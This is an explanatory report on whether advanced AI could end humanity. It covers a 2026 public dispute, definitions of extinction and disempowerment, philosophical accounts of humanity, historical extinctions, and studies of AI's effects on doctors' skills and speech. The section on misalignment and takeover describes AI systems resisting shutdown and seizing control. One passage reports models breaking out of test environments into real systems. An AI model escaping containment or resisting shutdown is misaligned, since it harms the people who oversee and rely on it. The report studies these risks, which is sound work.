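# Could advanced AI end humanity, or only change it?

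## What people mean when they say AI could end humanity

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity can mean several things. It can refer to the death of every human being, the loss of civilisation, or the loss of human control over the future, and people often switch between these meanings without noticing. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued over such claims for more than twenty years, and in September 2026 the argument reached a mass audience.

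### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent about three years, mostly at Anthropic's rival OpenAI, working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026). Coxon accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself, and wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views two days later.

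Coxon's sentence describes what other people believe could happen. Two former colleagues soon confirmed that description, in replies reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" but did not say what the similarly bad outcomes were. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was more specific. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, he said he meant "literally everyone on the planet dying" and thought this the most likely outcome.

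The sceptics in the same report asked how AI could end humanity. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, asked for a chain of physical evidence leading from software to mass death, and called the appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that it must be possible to disprove a scientific claim. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, granted that AI amplifies some of the risks around nuclear war but said the material danger lies in the weapons themselves. Soares thinks the details don't matter, because he believes a system far beyond human ability would find methods that no human can foresee. The two sides therefore disagree about both what AI can do and how much detail a warning needs before anyone should act on it. In a later post, which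 appears in Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*, Coxon conceded part of the complaint: "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios."

Other critics attacked the resignation as testimony. Forlini found the post vague and without proof, and quoted the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who observed that Coxon had not revealed any non-public information about either company. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne told Gulf News that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and help the laboratories recruit. The charge of self-interest fits Coxon badly, because he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, as he told Axios in *Scoop* (2026). He did keep a stake in OpenAI, and did not commit to giving its value away until November, after some public ridicule. His conduct is decent evidence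 that he is sincere, but much weaker evidence that he is right. Still, people inside the companies see models before the public does, which is why Axios thought it reckless to ignore warnings that it also called "impossible to validate or appraise".

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, also signed. Leaders from Meta had not signed, according to the Center's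 *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

The sentence gives no mechanism, date or probability. It does not even specify whose extinction, although the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke in the press release of "a threat to human existence". DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. The organisers kept the statement short because they wanted to publicise how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The list of signatories is good evidence that many did. But someone who put the risk at one in a thousand and someone who put it at one in two could both have signed, possibly with entirely different disasters in mind.

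### Four outcomes that go by one name

Four different futures hide behind the phrase "the end of humanity".

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. | AI systems cover the planet with computers and power plants until no person can live on it. |
| Irreversible collapse | People survive, but they lose civilisation and can never rebuild it. | Power grids and food supplies fail worldwide, and the scattered groups who live through it never regain the means to build a larger society. |
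| Permanent disempowerment | People survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose for good any real influence over the future. | Everyone draws a generous income from an economy that AI systems run, and no vote, strike or purchase can alter its course. |
| Transformation | Human bodies, minds or culture change greatly while people live on and keep a say in the change. | Over ten generations people take up implants and genetic changes that would astonish their ancestors, and each generation decides how far to go. |

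This report takes its definitions of extinction, collapse and disempowerment from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual study of how advanced AI might lead to each. Many writers group all three under "existential catastrophe", which means extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. A figure for "existential risk" therefore covers more than the risk that everyone dies.

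A population that can no longer have children is not yet extinct, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that getting from one condition to the other takes further assumptions about biology and technology. Collapse is irreversible only if recovery is out of reach, and recovery need not mean restoring today's institutions. A dark age of five hundred years that ended in a new civilisation would be terrible, but it would not count as irreversible collapse. Disempowerment differs from transformation in that people no longer have a say. The two can look alike from outside, since both may leave people healthy, rich and very unlike their great-grandparents.

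A loss of human influence could also lead to extinction. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a world in which AI takes over work and decisions step by step until human influence is gone. In the milder version, people keep their purchasing power while their share in economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction, but an argument that people would lose influence doesn't by itself establish that they would die.

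People blur these distinctions in everyday use. "Doom", the insiders' shorthand, means literal extinction to some people, while others include civilisation's collapse or humanity's loss of control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains. The article's own headline is about killing everyone, but the dangers it lists include a cyberattack that cripples infrastructure and a concentration of power that brings down civilisation, either of which could leave many people alive. Sienicki and Sienicki ask in their title how AI could "eliminate" humanity, but they include permanent disempowerment, which people might survive in material comfort. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a call for a ban with more than 71,000 signatures, lists disempowerment, loss of control and "potential human extinction" in one sentence of its preamble. Usage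 has also changed over time. In the 2023 press release, Hendrycks listed disempowerment among AI's immediate risks, separately from the threat to human existence, whereas Kulveit and colleagues consider permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe in itself.

People also describe the transformation of humanity as an ending, though less often. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) opens with the hope of the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil that technology will extend life and free the mind from the body. They present this as a kind of paradise, but Thelot's title makes it sound like the end of the world.

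### Superintelligence, misalignment and takeover

Most of the warnings concern machines that do not exist yet. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, from mathematics and engineering to strategy and persuasion. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system roughly as capable as people at most such work, and researchers tend to see it as the stage before superintelligence. Journalists sometimes use the two terms interchangeably, as Gulf News does. Coxon worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little human help. He told AFP, in the interview that The Standard published, that this could compress decades of AI research into months.

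Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. It requires neither malice nor consciousness. Developers shape a modern model by training it, and the goals it learns can differ from the ones they wanted, just as a school that rewards exam marks may produce pupils who are only good at exams. Owners can switch off a weak system that has the wrong goal. The fear is that a more capable system would recognize that being switched off would stop it from reaching its goal, and would try to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly, to mean how well any system, including an economy or a state, satisfies what people want. In their usage, a society could become misaligned even if each AI in it did exactly what its owner asked.

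In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. This need not involve killing anyone, so a forecast of takeover should not be read as a forecast of extinction. Disaster could also happen without a takeover. People could use an obedient AI to make a biological weapon, or humans could slowly lose influence without any seizure of power, as Kulveit and colleagues describe.

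As of November 2026, the strongest systems include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, thinks superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year. Models can already act on computers without step-by-step direction. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that models from both companies broke out of test environments over the summer and got into real computer systems. But Coxon and Hubinger both said in September that current models pose no threat of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

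Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* that, after a November study of how quickly AI is accelerating AI research, the researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Christiano referred to takeover rather than extinction. Mowshowitz, who shares much of the worry, added that the terms under discussion need better definitions.

### Three questions in one dispute

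The dispute mixes three questions: whether the idea of an end to humanity is coherent, whether AI could cause it, and whether "the end of humanity" is the right description of what would have happened. An argument about one may leave another open. Soares predicts that people will die, so the reply that humanity has always changed and survived doesn't address his prediction. Similarly, doubts that software could create a plague don't settle whether a world of uploaded minds would still be a human one.

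On Soares's reading, the idea is clearly coherent, because there could be a last human, as there has been a last member of many other species. Looser readings are harder to make sense of, because a population that changes slowly over a very long time has no obvious final day, and because writers disagree about whether "humanity" means only the biological species. However well the latest AI model performs, conceptual analysis can sort out which readings make sense, and history and biology can help by showing how species and cultures have disappeared or turned into something else.

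Evidence bears heavily on whether AI could end humanity, which is a question of cause and effect. Researchers use theoretical arguments to try to establish how a very capable system would tend to behave, and scenario studies to test whether that behavior could physically lead to humanity's end. Tests and incidents show what existing systems do. Surveys and forecasts record what informed people expect, which is useful where there is little direct evidence but only as reliable as those people's reasons.

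Sienicki and Sienicki break a sudden catastrophe into steps. An AI-related hazard has to produce serious effects in the world, the effects have to spread, attempts to intervene have to fail, the damage has to reach the scale of civilisation, and then preservation and recovery have to fail as well. Some of these steps may happen together, but each needs its own argument, and evidence for one does not establish the others. For example, the break-outs of summer 2026 are real evidence about containment, but not about whether people in remote places would outlive a pandemic. Extinction needs the strongest proof, because human populations are widely dispersed, live in very different circumstances and can adapt. Permanent disempowerment involves different steps, in which authority passes to AI systems, human agency wears away, and every realistic means of getting it back disappears. Handing over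 decisions does not amount to disempowerment while people can still take them back.

Finally, people who agreed on the course of events might still disagree about what to call it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) treats as a separate premise the claim that the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, and he allows that a reader could reject it. Someone who expected the AI systems to create a good future would consider the loss much smaller. Thought experiments about machine successors test such judgements by fixing the facts and leaving open only whether anything of value has been lost. Framing experiments, in which researchers describe an outcome in different words and compare the responses, measure how much the wording sways people, but whether the wording is apt has to be argued separately.

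## What would count as the end of humanity

Whether a future disaster would end humanity depends partly on what "humanity" means. Analyzing a definition can show which cases it covers and whether it is consistent, but not how likely those cases are.

### Definitions of humanity

In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns starts from the Cambridge English Dictionary's definition of humanity as all living human beings. On this definition, humanity ends when the last *Homo sapiens* dies, just as the dodo went extinct when the last dodo died.

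Much of the writing on existential risk uses a wider meaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In a 2013 paper, which Finneron-Burns quotes, he used "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life rather than the biological species, because the boundaries of a species need not match what people have reason to value. For now only humans fit that definition, but a machine built on Earth might fit it later.

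In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord speaks of humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons. If people "somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents", he wants "humanity" to include them too. A brilliant machine with no grasp of right and wrong could therefore count as humanity under Bostrom's wording but not under Ord's.

Finneron-Burns defends a stricter definition, which requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. She admits that anyone who insists on bodies has to explain why they matter. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, she answers that it matters to us who does the science and paints the pictures because we feel kinship with our own kind, even though it may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos. Mantella (2026), in *La dictadura del futuro*, expects instead that hardly anyone in the Western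 world would mind leaving the species behind if they kept the ability to feel, think, speak and judge. Both writers are guessing at what other people care about, and neither cites a survey.

### Cases that separate the definitions

Finneron-Burns tests the definitions on invented cases. In one, Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. Humans are not extinct, but she doubts that anyone who works to reduce existential risk would be comforted to hear that a few happy people had survived. Bostrom would not, at least if the survivors were miserable, because he counts a future in which a small population "ekes out a miserable existence" as an existential catastrophe, even though intelligent life goes on.

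In the Stupid Virus case, an infection spreads across the Earth and takes away people's ability to reason. They are still *Homo sapiens*, but they can no longer use complex language, make art or do science. A reviewer of the paper suggested a variant in which people depend on technology so heavily that they lose their intelligence. In Hell on Earth, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps after a climate catastrophe or under a totalitarian world government.

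Finneron-Burns also imagines that conscious AI replaces humanity, or that everyone becomes an upload, a mind transferred from a brain to a computer that reproduces the brain's workings. No human being is left alive, but the machines go on making discoveries, creating art and feeling emotions.

Finneron-Burns takes one more case from Frick (2020), *On the survival of humanity*. Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. Near the end of the article, he imagines people living in separate generations, one after another, each starting from scratch and unaware that anyone came before. The species survives, he writes, but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". He doesn't define the term himself. Finneron-Burns infers that what is missing includes people's knowledge of, and connection with, past and future generations.

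Applied strictly, the four definitions give the verdicts below. Several of these are inferences from the wording, since no author ruled on every case.

| Case | All living humans | Earth-originating intelligent life (Bostrom) | Moral agents, human or new (Ord) | Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing (Finneron-Burns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and no intelligent successor remains | Ended | Ended | Ended | Ended |
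| Uploads or conscious, moral AI systems replace everyone | Ended | Continues | Continues | Ended |
| A last few people survive | Continues | Continues | Continues | Ended |
| A virus removes reason | Continues | Unclear: how much intelligence is enough? | Arguably ended, because nobody can respond to moral reasons | Ended |
| Everyone lives in misery | Continues | Continues | Continues | Ended |
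| No generation knows of earlier ones | Continues | Continues | Continues | Probably ended, because no culture passes on |
| People live well but have lost power to AI for good | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues while reason, culture and flourishing last |

If people permanently lost power but lived in comfort, humanity would not have ended on any of these definitions. People who call this an ending are appealing to the loss of potential, which Bostrom and Ord include in their definitions of existential catastrophe. Potential is harder to define than death. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, points out that no fact settles what it means. A transhumanist, who wants technology to take people beyond their present biology, may measure it by growth in knowledge and wealth, while an anarcho-primitivist may think life will reach its full potential when people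 return to hunting and gathering. "Permanently" is also a problem, because a civilisation that was crippled for a billion years and then recovered would not have suffered an existential catastrophe. "Intelligent life" is unclear too, since some would remain if a volcanic winter killed every human but spared the chimpanzees.

Finneron-Burns's definition avoids the word "potential" but has an odd consequence. If the misery lifted after fifty years, or the virus wore off, then by her account humanity would have gone extinct and come back, with the same people alive throughout. Her judgment about the last few survivors also depends on a prediction that so small a group is unlikely to flourish or keep up scientific and cultural progress.

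She herself notes that flourishing might be part of what humanity is, or it might be what makes humanity worth preserving. On the second reading, humanity survives in Hell on Earth but has lost its value. She finds Frick unclear on the point and sees hints in Ord that flourishing is part of the meaning of "humanity", in which case his verdict on universal misery would change. The second reading seems better because it allows someone to say that people still exist and that their condition is dreadful, without calling them extinct.

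### Types of extinction

In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2023) distinguishes at least six types of human extinction by what comes afterwards, and says three of them matter most for AI. Terminal extinction means that *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. Final extinction means that it dies out and leaves no successors. In another essay from the same year, Torres (2023) treats final extinction as the "prototypical conception", a complete end to the human story. Normative extinction means that humanity has successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness or a certain moral status.

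Torres applies these types to a familiar example in which someone gives an AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it kills everyone for the atoms in their bodies. The extinction is terminal because *Homo sapiens* is gone for good. It is not final, because the AI still exists and Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor. It is normative because a machine that only makes paperclips lacks nearly everything people hoped for in a successor. Under this definition, extinction caused by an AI that keeps running can never be final. It would be final if people used an AI to design a plague that killed everyone, and the computers then failed because there were no engineers to maintain them.

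Mantella uses the categories more loosely. He distinguishes phyletic extinction, the end of the biological species, from normative extinction, the end of whatever properties people consider important, and notes that either could happen without the other. His example of normative extinction is the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes*, in which *Homo sapiens* survives but loses its humanity. Torres's definition would exclude the film's humans because they are the same species, not its successors. The Stupid Virus would also count as a normative extinction in Mantella's sense.

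Torres also distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) compares this to the difference between dying and being dead. A person may fear a painful death but not non-existence, or may fear both.

People who agree that extinction would be bad can disagree about which stage makes it bad. On what Torres calls equivalence views, only Going Extinct can be bad, because of the suffering and the lives cut short. These views imply that nothing bad would happen if everyone freely chose not to have children and the last generation died peacefully in old age. On further-loss views, Being Extinct is also bad, because it rules out future happiness, leaves science and other shared projects unfinished, or removes the only moral beings in the universe. The Victorian utilitarian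 Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Pro-extinctionists hold that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most condemn any method that would kill people or make them suffer.

*Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) illustrates the stakes with three scenarios from the philosopher Derek Parfit: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because killing the last 1% also prevents every future generation. On a graph of badness against the number of deaths, equivalence theorists would draw a line that climbs steadily and levels off at the last death, while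 Parfit's line would rise sharply there.

Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The key difference from extinction seems to be that others will outlive them. A warning that AI could end humanity may therefore be about the deaths, or about the absence of anyone afterwards. Both concerns are coherent, but someone who cares only about the deaths will not be moved by calculations of how many people might have lived in the far future.

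### How many people make a humanity?

One objection to talk of an ending is that nobody can say at what point humanity would have ended. Finneron-Burns asks in a footnote whether two or three surviving humans would count as humanity, if one perhaps would not. This resembles the ancient puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. She treats the lack of a clear answer as further evidence that "human beings collectively" is not a very useful definition.

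Biology does not supply a number either. Torres mentions estimates from 150 to 40,000 people for the minimum viable population, the smallest with enough genetic diversity for the species to persist. Even an exact figure would only mark the point at which a population had become too small to last, and the people in it would still be alive.

A vague boundary still leaves clear cases on both sides. It may be unclear how few grains make a heap, but a million piled together are enough and zero are not. Likewise, eight billion people are certainly enough for a humanity, and if no people are left, there is no humanity on any definition that requires living humans.

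The dictionary definition is also less vague than the footnote suggests. On that definition, humanity ends when the last person dies, so we don't have to decide how many people it takes to make a humanity. Finneron-Burns's definition has more borderline cases, because it doesn't specify how much culture and flourishing there must be or how many people must share in them. If vagueness were a good reason to reject a definition, it would be a stronger reason to reject hers.

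The objection is persuasive in cases where people change and nobody dies early. *Extinct and Alive* (2022) argues that new technologies can alter a group of organisms so much that it may be appropriate to call the change "extinction", while granting that the loss of the last few individuals still matters. If the same reasoning applied to people who edited their genes over many generations, there might be no fact about which generation was the last human one. A forecast that humanity will end by turning into something else therefore needs a stated threshold, unlike Soares's forecast that everyone will die.

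### Can an abstraction die?

Another objection is that "humanity" is an abstraction, and only living things can die. Common usage gives this some support. Finneron-Burns observes that humanity often sounds like "some corporate entity, independent of its constituent parts". Ord writes that humanity is remarkable in a way the individual human is not, because people could form something greater than themselves by cooperating. Used this way, the word refers to something that stays the same while new people replace every individual in it.

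Ord also writes of "our potential". Finneron-Burns, then forty, replies that she probably has about forty-three years left and is unlikely to make a scientific discovery or sing at the Royal Opera House. The potential Ord has in mind belongs to her only as a member of the group. In *Whose Survival?*, Højme (2019) makes the related political criticism that transhumanists claim to be concerned for all of humanity, but the practical implications of their universal notion of humanity do not match that claim.

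Finneron-Burns shows how the ambiguity can undermine an argument. Frick holds that people can cherish and protect a valuable thing without wanting more instances of it. Finneron-Burns asks whether that thing is humanity or individual humans. If it is humanity, there can't be more instances, because people on several planets would still be one humanity. If it is individual humans, people could respect their value without creating new ones, and the species would die out. Frick has told her that he does not intend that conclusion. Humanity, unlike the Great Sphinx of Giza, lasts only if new people replace those who die. Finneron-Burns therefore compares it to a forest. Preserving a forest doesn't require more forests, but it does require new trees to replace the old ones.

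Her comparison also answers the complaint about abstraction. A forest is not identical to any one tree and can outlast all the trees now in it, but it ends if every tree is felled and none grows back. Humanity can depend on its members in the same way without being identical to any of them.

Even someone who rejects collective entities altogether can make sense of the warning that AI could end humanity. Equivalence theorists, Torres among them, think "extinction" in a global catastrophe is just a name for the upper limit of casualties. On that view, nothing called humanity dies in addition to the people, but the claim that AI could kill everyone is as meaningful as the claim that it could kill half of all people. Rejecting collective entities does cast doubt on the further claim that humanity's end would be a loss over and above those deaths, which needs a separate defence.

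### Definitions on which everyone could die and humanity survive

The death of every person would end humanity under the dictionary's definition and Finneron-Burns's, whatever came afterwards. Under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, humanity would continue if suitable machines remained. It could also continue under a definition that Finneron-Burns considers and rejects, in which humanity consists of achievements, abilities and flourishing, no matter who has them. Whether such a replacement would be good or bad is a separate question.

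In the 2015 article, Torres illustrates the problem with a story in which the first human mind to be uploaded belongs to a religious extremist. It copies itself many times, and the copies build minds far cleverer than any human. These machines inherit the extremist's beliefs and destroy humanity, then settle the galaxy, grow enormously rich and live happily. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and, at least by transhumanist standards, fulfilled its potential. Under Bostrom's 2002 definition, this is not an existential catastrophe, even though the machines have killed everyone. Torres adds that Bostrom does regard this kind of outcome as an existential risk, so his definition doesn't match his own judgement.

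Defining existential risk as the extinction of *Homo sapiens* has the opposite problem. Over millions of years, natural selection might turn *Homo sapiens* into a wiser, healthier and kinder species, a change biologists call pseudo-extinction. The definition would count this good outcome as a catastrophe.

Torres tentatively proposed that the group at risk should be "either our current population or any future population that we care about". This definition covers both stories, but it makes whether a catastrophe has occurred depend on who "we" are. Two observers who care about different populations could disagree about the same events. If other people are supposed to check a claim, it is safer to state which beings would be dead and argue about their successors separately.

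Torres later argued that the wider definitions make "I oppose human extinction" meaningless until the speaker explains the terms, because someone who wants to preserve the species and someone who would welcome its replacement can both say it. That is a fair criticism of the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which does not specify whose extinction it means. But in the article about that statement, Torres also says that the believers in a digital future who inspired it "aren't too worried about whether Homo sapiens exists or not". The definition alone doesn't support that charge, because a person can include future machines in "humanity" and still think it monstrous to kill eight billion people. In 2025 Torres wrote that nearly everyone, including most pro-extinctionists, agrees that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will.

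## What past extinctions and cultural losses show about survival through change

A common reply to the warning about AI is that humanity has changed many times and is still here. In its strongest form, this persistence objection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans have changed in body, language, belief and way of life many times.
2. Many of these changes looked like the end to some of the people who lived through them.
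3. Humanity continued after every one of them.
4. AI will bring another change of the same kind.
5. Therefore AI will probably change humanity without ending it.

People who make the argument tend to leave out the fourth premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. A bridge that has carried lorries for forty years will probably carry the next one, provided that lorry weighs about as much as the others. Similarly, to judge whether AI belongs on the list, we need to know what the earlier changes had in common.

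### Extinctions with and without descendants

Pseudo-extinction, in which a species disappears by evolving into another, is the clearest example of the objection. The old species is gone, although every generation had children and no member had to die early.

Dinosaurs are the usual example of survival through change, since birds descend from some small feathered dinosaurs. Others, such as *Triceratops*, have no living descendants, so it is wrong to say that dinosaurs as a whole merely changed. In the line that led to birds, some animals always lived long enough to breed.

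The Neanderthals are a closer comparison, because they were a kind of human. Their line separated from ours between about 520,000 and 630,000 years ago, and they spread from the Iberian Peninsula to the Altai Mountains of Central Asia. They died out about 40,000 years ago, after living alongside modern humans for several thousand years. The two groups had children together, and many living people carry Neanderthal DNA. *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* (Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues, 2026) puts the Neanderthal share of the genome at about 2% on average in people of non-African descent, and between 1% and 4% in individuals. *Ancient DNA from the Green Sahara reveals ancestral North African lineage* gives a range of 1.4% to 2.36% for most groups descended from the migration out of Africa, and reports none in the other sub-Saharan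 African genomes it compared.

The share of Neanderthal DNA was once larger. It may have reached 6% to 10% in the first few generations after the groups mixed, then fallen within another 10 to 20 generations as natural selection removed harmful variants. Two early modern human genomes from Europe contain 2.9% Neanderthal DNA, according to *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*. In a sample of 715 ancient Europeans, Tsoupas and colleagues found an average of 2.42% in hunter-gatherers and 2.08% in the farmers who later spread across the continent.

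The Neanderthal population disappeared, though a small part of its genome survived in modern humans. DNA from some of the last Neanderthals gives little support to the idea that they lived on by becoming part of us. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* describes ten who lived between about 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, when modern humans were already in Europe. Their genomes lack the long stretches of modern human DNA that a recent modern human ancestor should have left. Ten individuals from one region can't rule out mixing elsewhere, but these Neanderthals were not gradually turning into modern humans.

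The Neanderthals are also a counterexample to the objection's reasoning, because they died out after surviving every change for hundreds of thousands of years. A Neanderthal living 45,000 years ago could have cited that record to conclude that their kind would survive the arrival of modern humans. Researchers still disagree about why the Neanderthals died out, so the case doesn't prove that a more capable rival will wipe out a weaker one.

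### Peoples and languages after catastrophe

The history of the Americas supports the objection better. Some 60 million people lived there at the end of the fifteenth century, and the European conquest led to the deaths of about 56 million, roughly 90% of the indigenous population. Pruitt (2019) reports these estimates from *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019). According to Vice, smallpox, measles and other imported diseases caused most of the deaths, and war, slavery and famine caused a smaller share. The figures are reconstructions, since no census covered the two continents in 1491. Koch and colleagues investigated whether the loss of so many farmers, and the regrowth of plants on their fields, explains a fall in atmospheric carbon dioxide in the late 1500s and early 1600s.

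An average of 90% hides large differences between peoples. Some disappeared, while others lost most of their members and rebuilt. For those who rebuilt, the third premise is true, but in a sense that few outsiders would find comforting. The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte argues that indigenous peoples have already been through much of what others now dread from climate change, including the loss of homelands and of the plants and animals they lived with. Indigenous people today, he says, live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia. The Potawatomi still exist, with their own government and plans. It would be wrong to say that they ended, or to infer from their survival that the catastrophe was not so bad.

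Languages can disappear while the descendants of their speakers live on. Marie Smith Jones, the last native speaker of Eyak, a language of southern Alaska, died in 2008, but there are still Eyak people. Languages usually die because parents, often under pressure from schools and governments, bring up their children in another one. Latin's disappearance was more like a pseudo-extinction, because its speakers kept passing it on to their children, and over the centuries it turned into French, Spanish and Italian. Cornish lost its last traditional speakers around the end of the eighteenth century, but enthusiasts later learned it from old texts and taught it to others. A language can therefore come back if it leaves records and people want to speak it, though whatever its speakers never wrote down is usually lost for good.

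### Changes that AI is already making

Some effects of AI on skills and language are now measurable. The best-known result on skills comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which compared examinations that doctors did without the system in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

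The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so the true effect could be small or very large. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and these adenomas matter most. The study was also observational, and the two groups of patients differed. More of the later patients were men, who have adenomas more often, so this difference would have hidden part of a fall rather than created one. Zhou still considers differences between the groups a major concern, because adjusting for the known ones may not remove their whole effect. Zhou also notes that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking.

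A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between the inexperienced doctors, the group's change from before AI to after it was close to zero. Over the same period, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

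The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did the unassisted examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill might fade once doctors stop using AI. Their trial is weak evidence for this, because some inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase and the number of larger polyps is a stand-in for the number of adenomas.

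A third study followed Japanese doctors for three years and found that their unassisted detection did not decline. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, reports that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers, proportionally, in examinations without AI as in those with it. The letter suggests that the AI might draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If so, doctors' measured skill could stay level while they missed more dangerous growths when using AI. Sánchez (2026) reviewed the evidence in October in *Augmentation or erosion?* and rated the Polish result as a signal from a weak design. That seems right, although the review did not include the Norwegian trial, which would have further weakened the case for lasting loss.

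AI has also changed how people talk. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 824,634 podcast episodes of unscripted conversation for *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), whose data now run to April 2026. They compared the use of each word that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", with a blend of other words whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than this comparison predicted. It then fell to 15% below the prediction, after journalists and social media users had made it notorious as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI's newer models had largely stopped using it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" kept their gains.

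Yakura and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot could cause such a change. In their experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". A few minutes later, when the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 of them had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The experiment covered a single session with native English speakers recruited online, and podcasters don't represent people in general. Even so, the two halves of the study support each other, and together they indicate that people pick up words from machines without noticing and can drop a word once they recognise where it came from.

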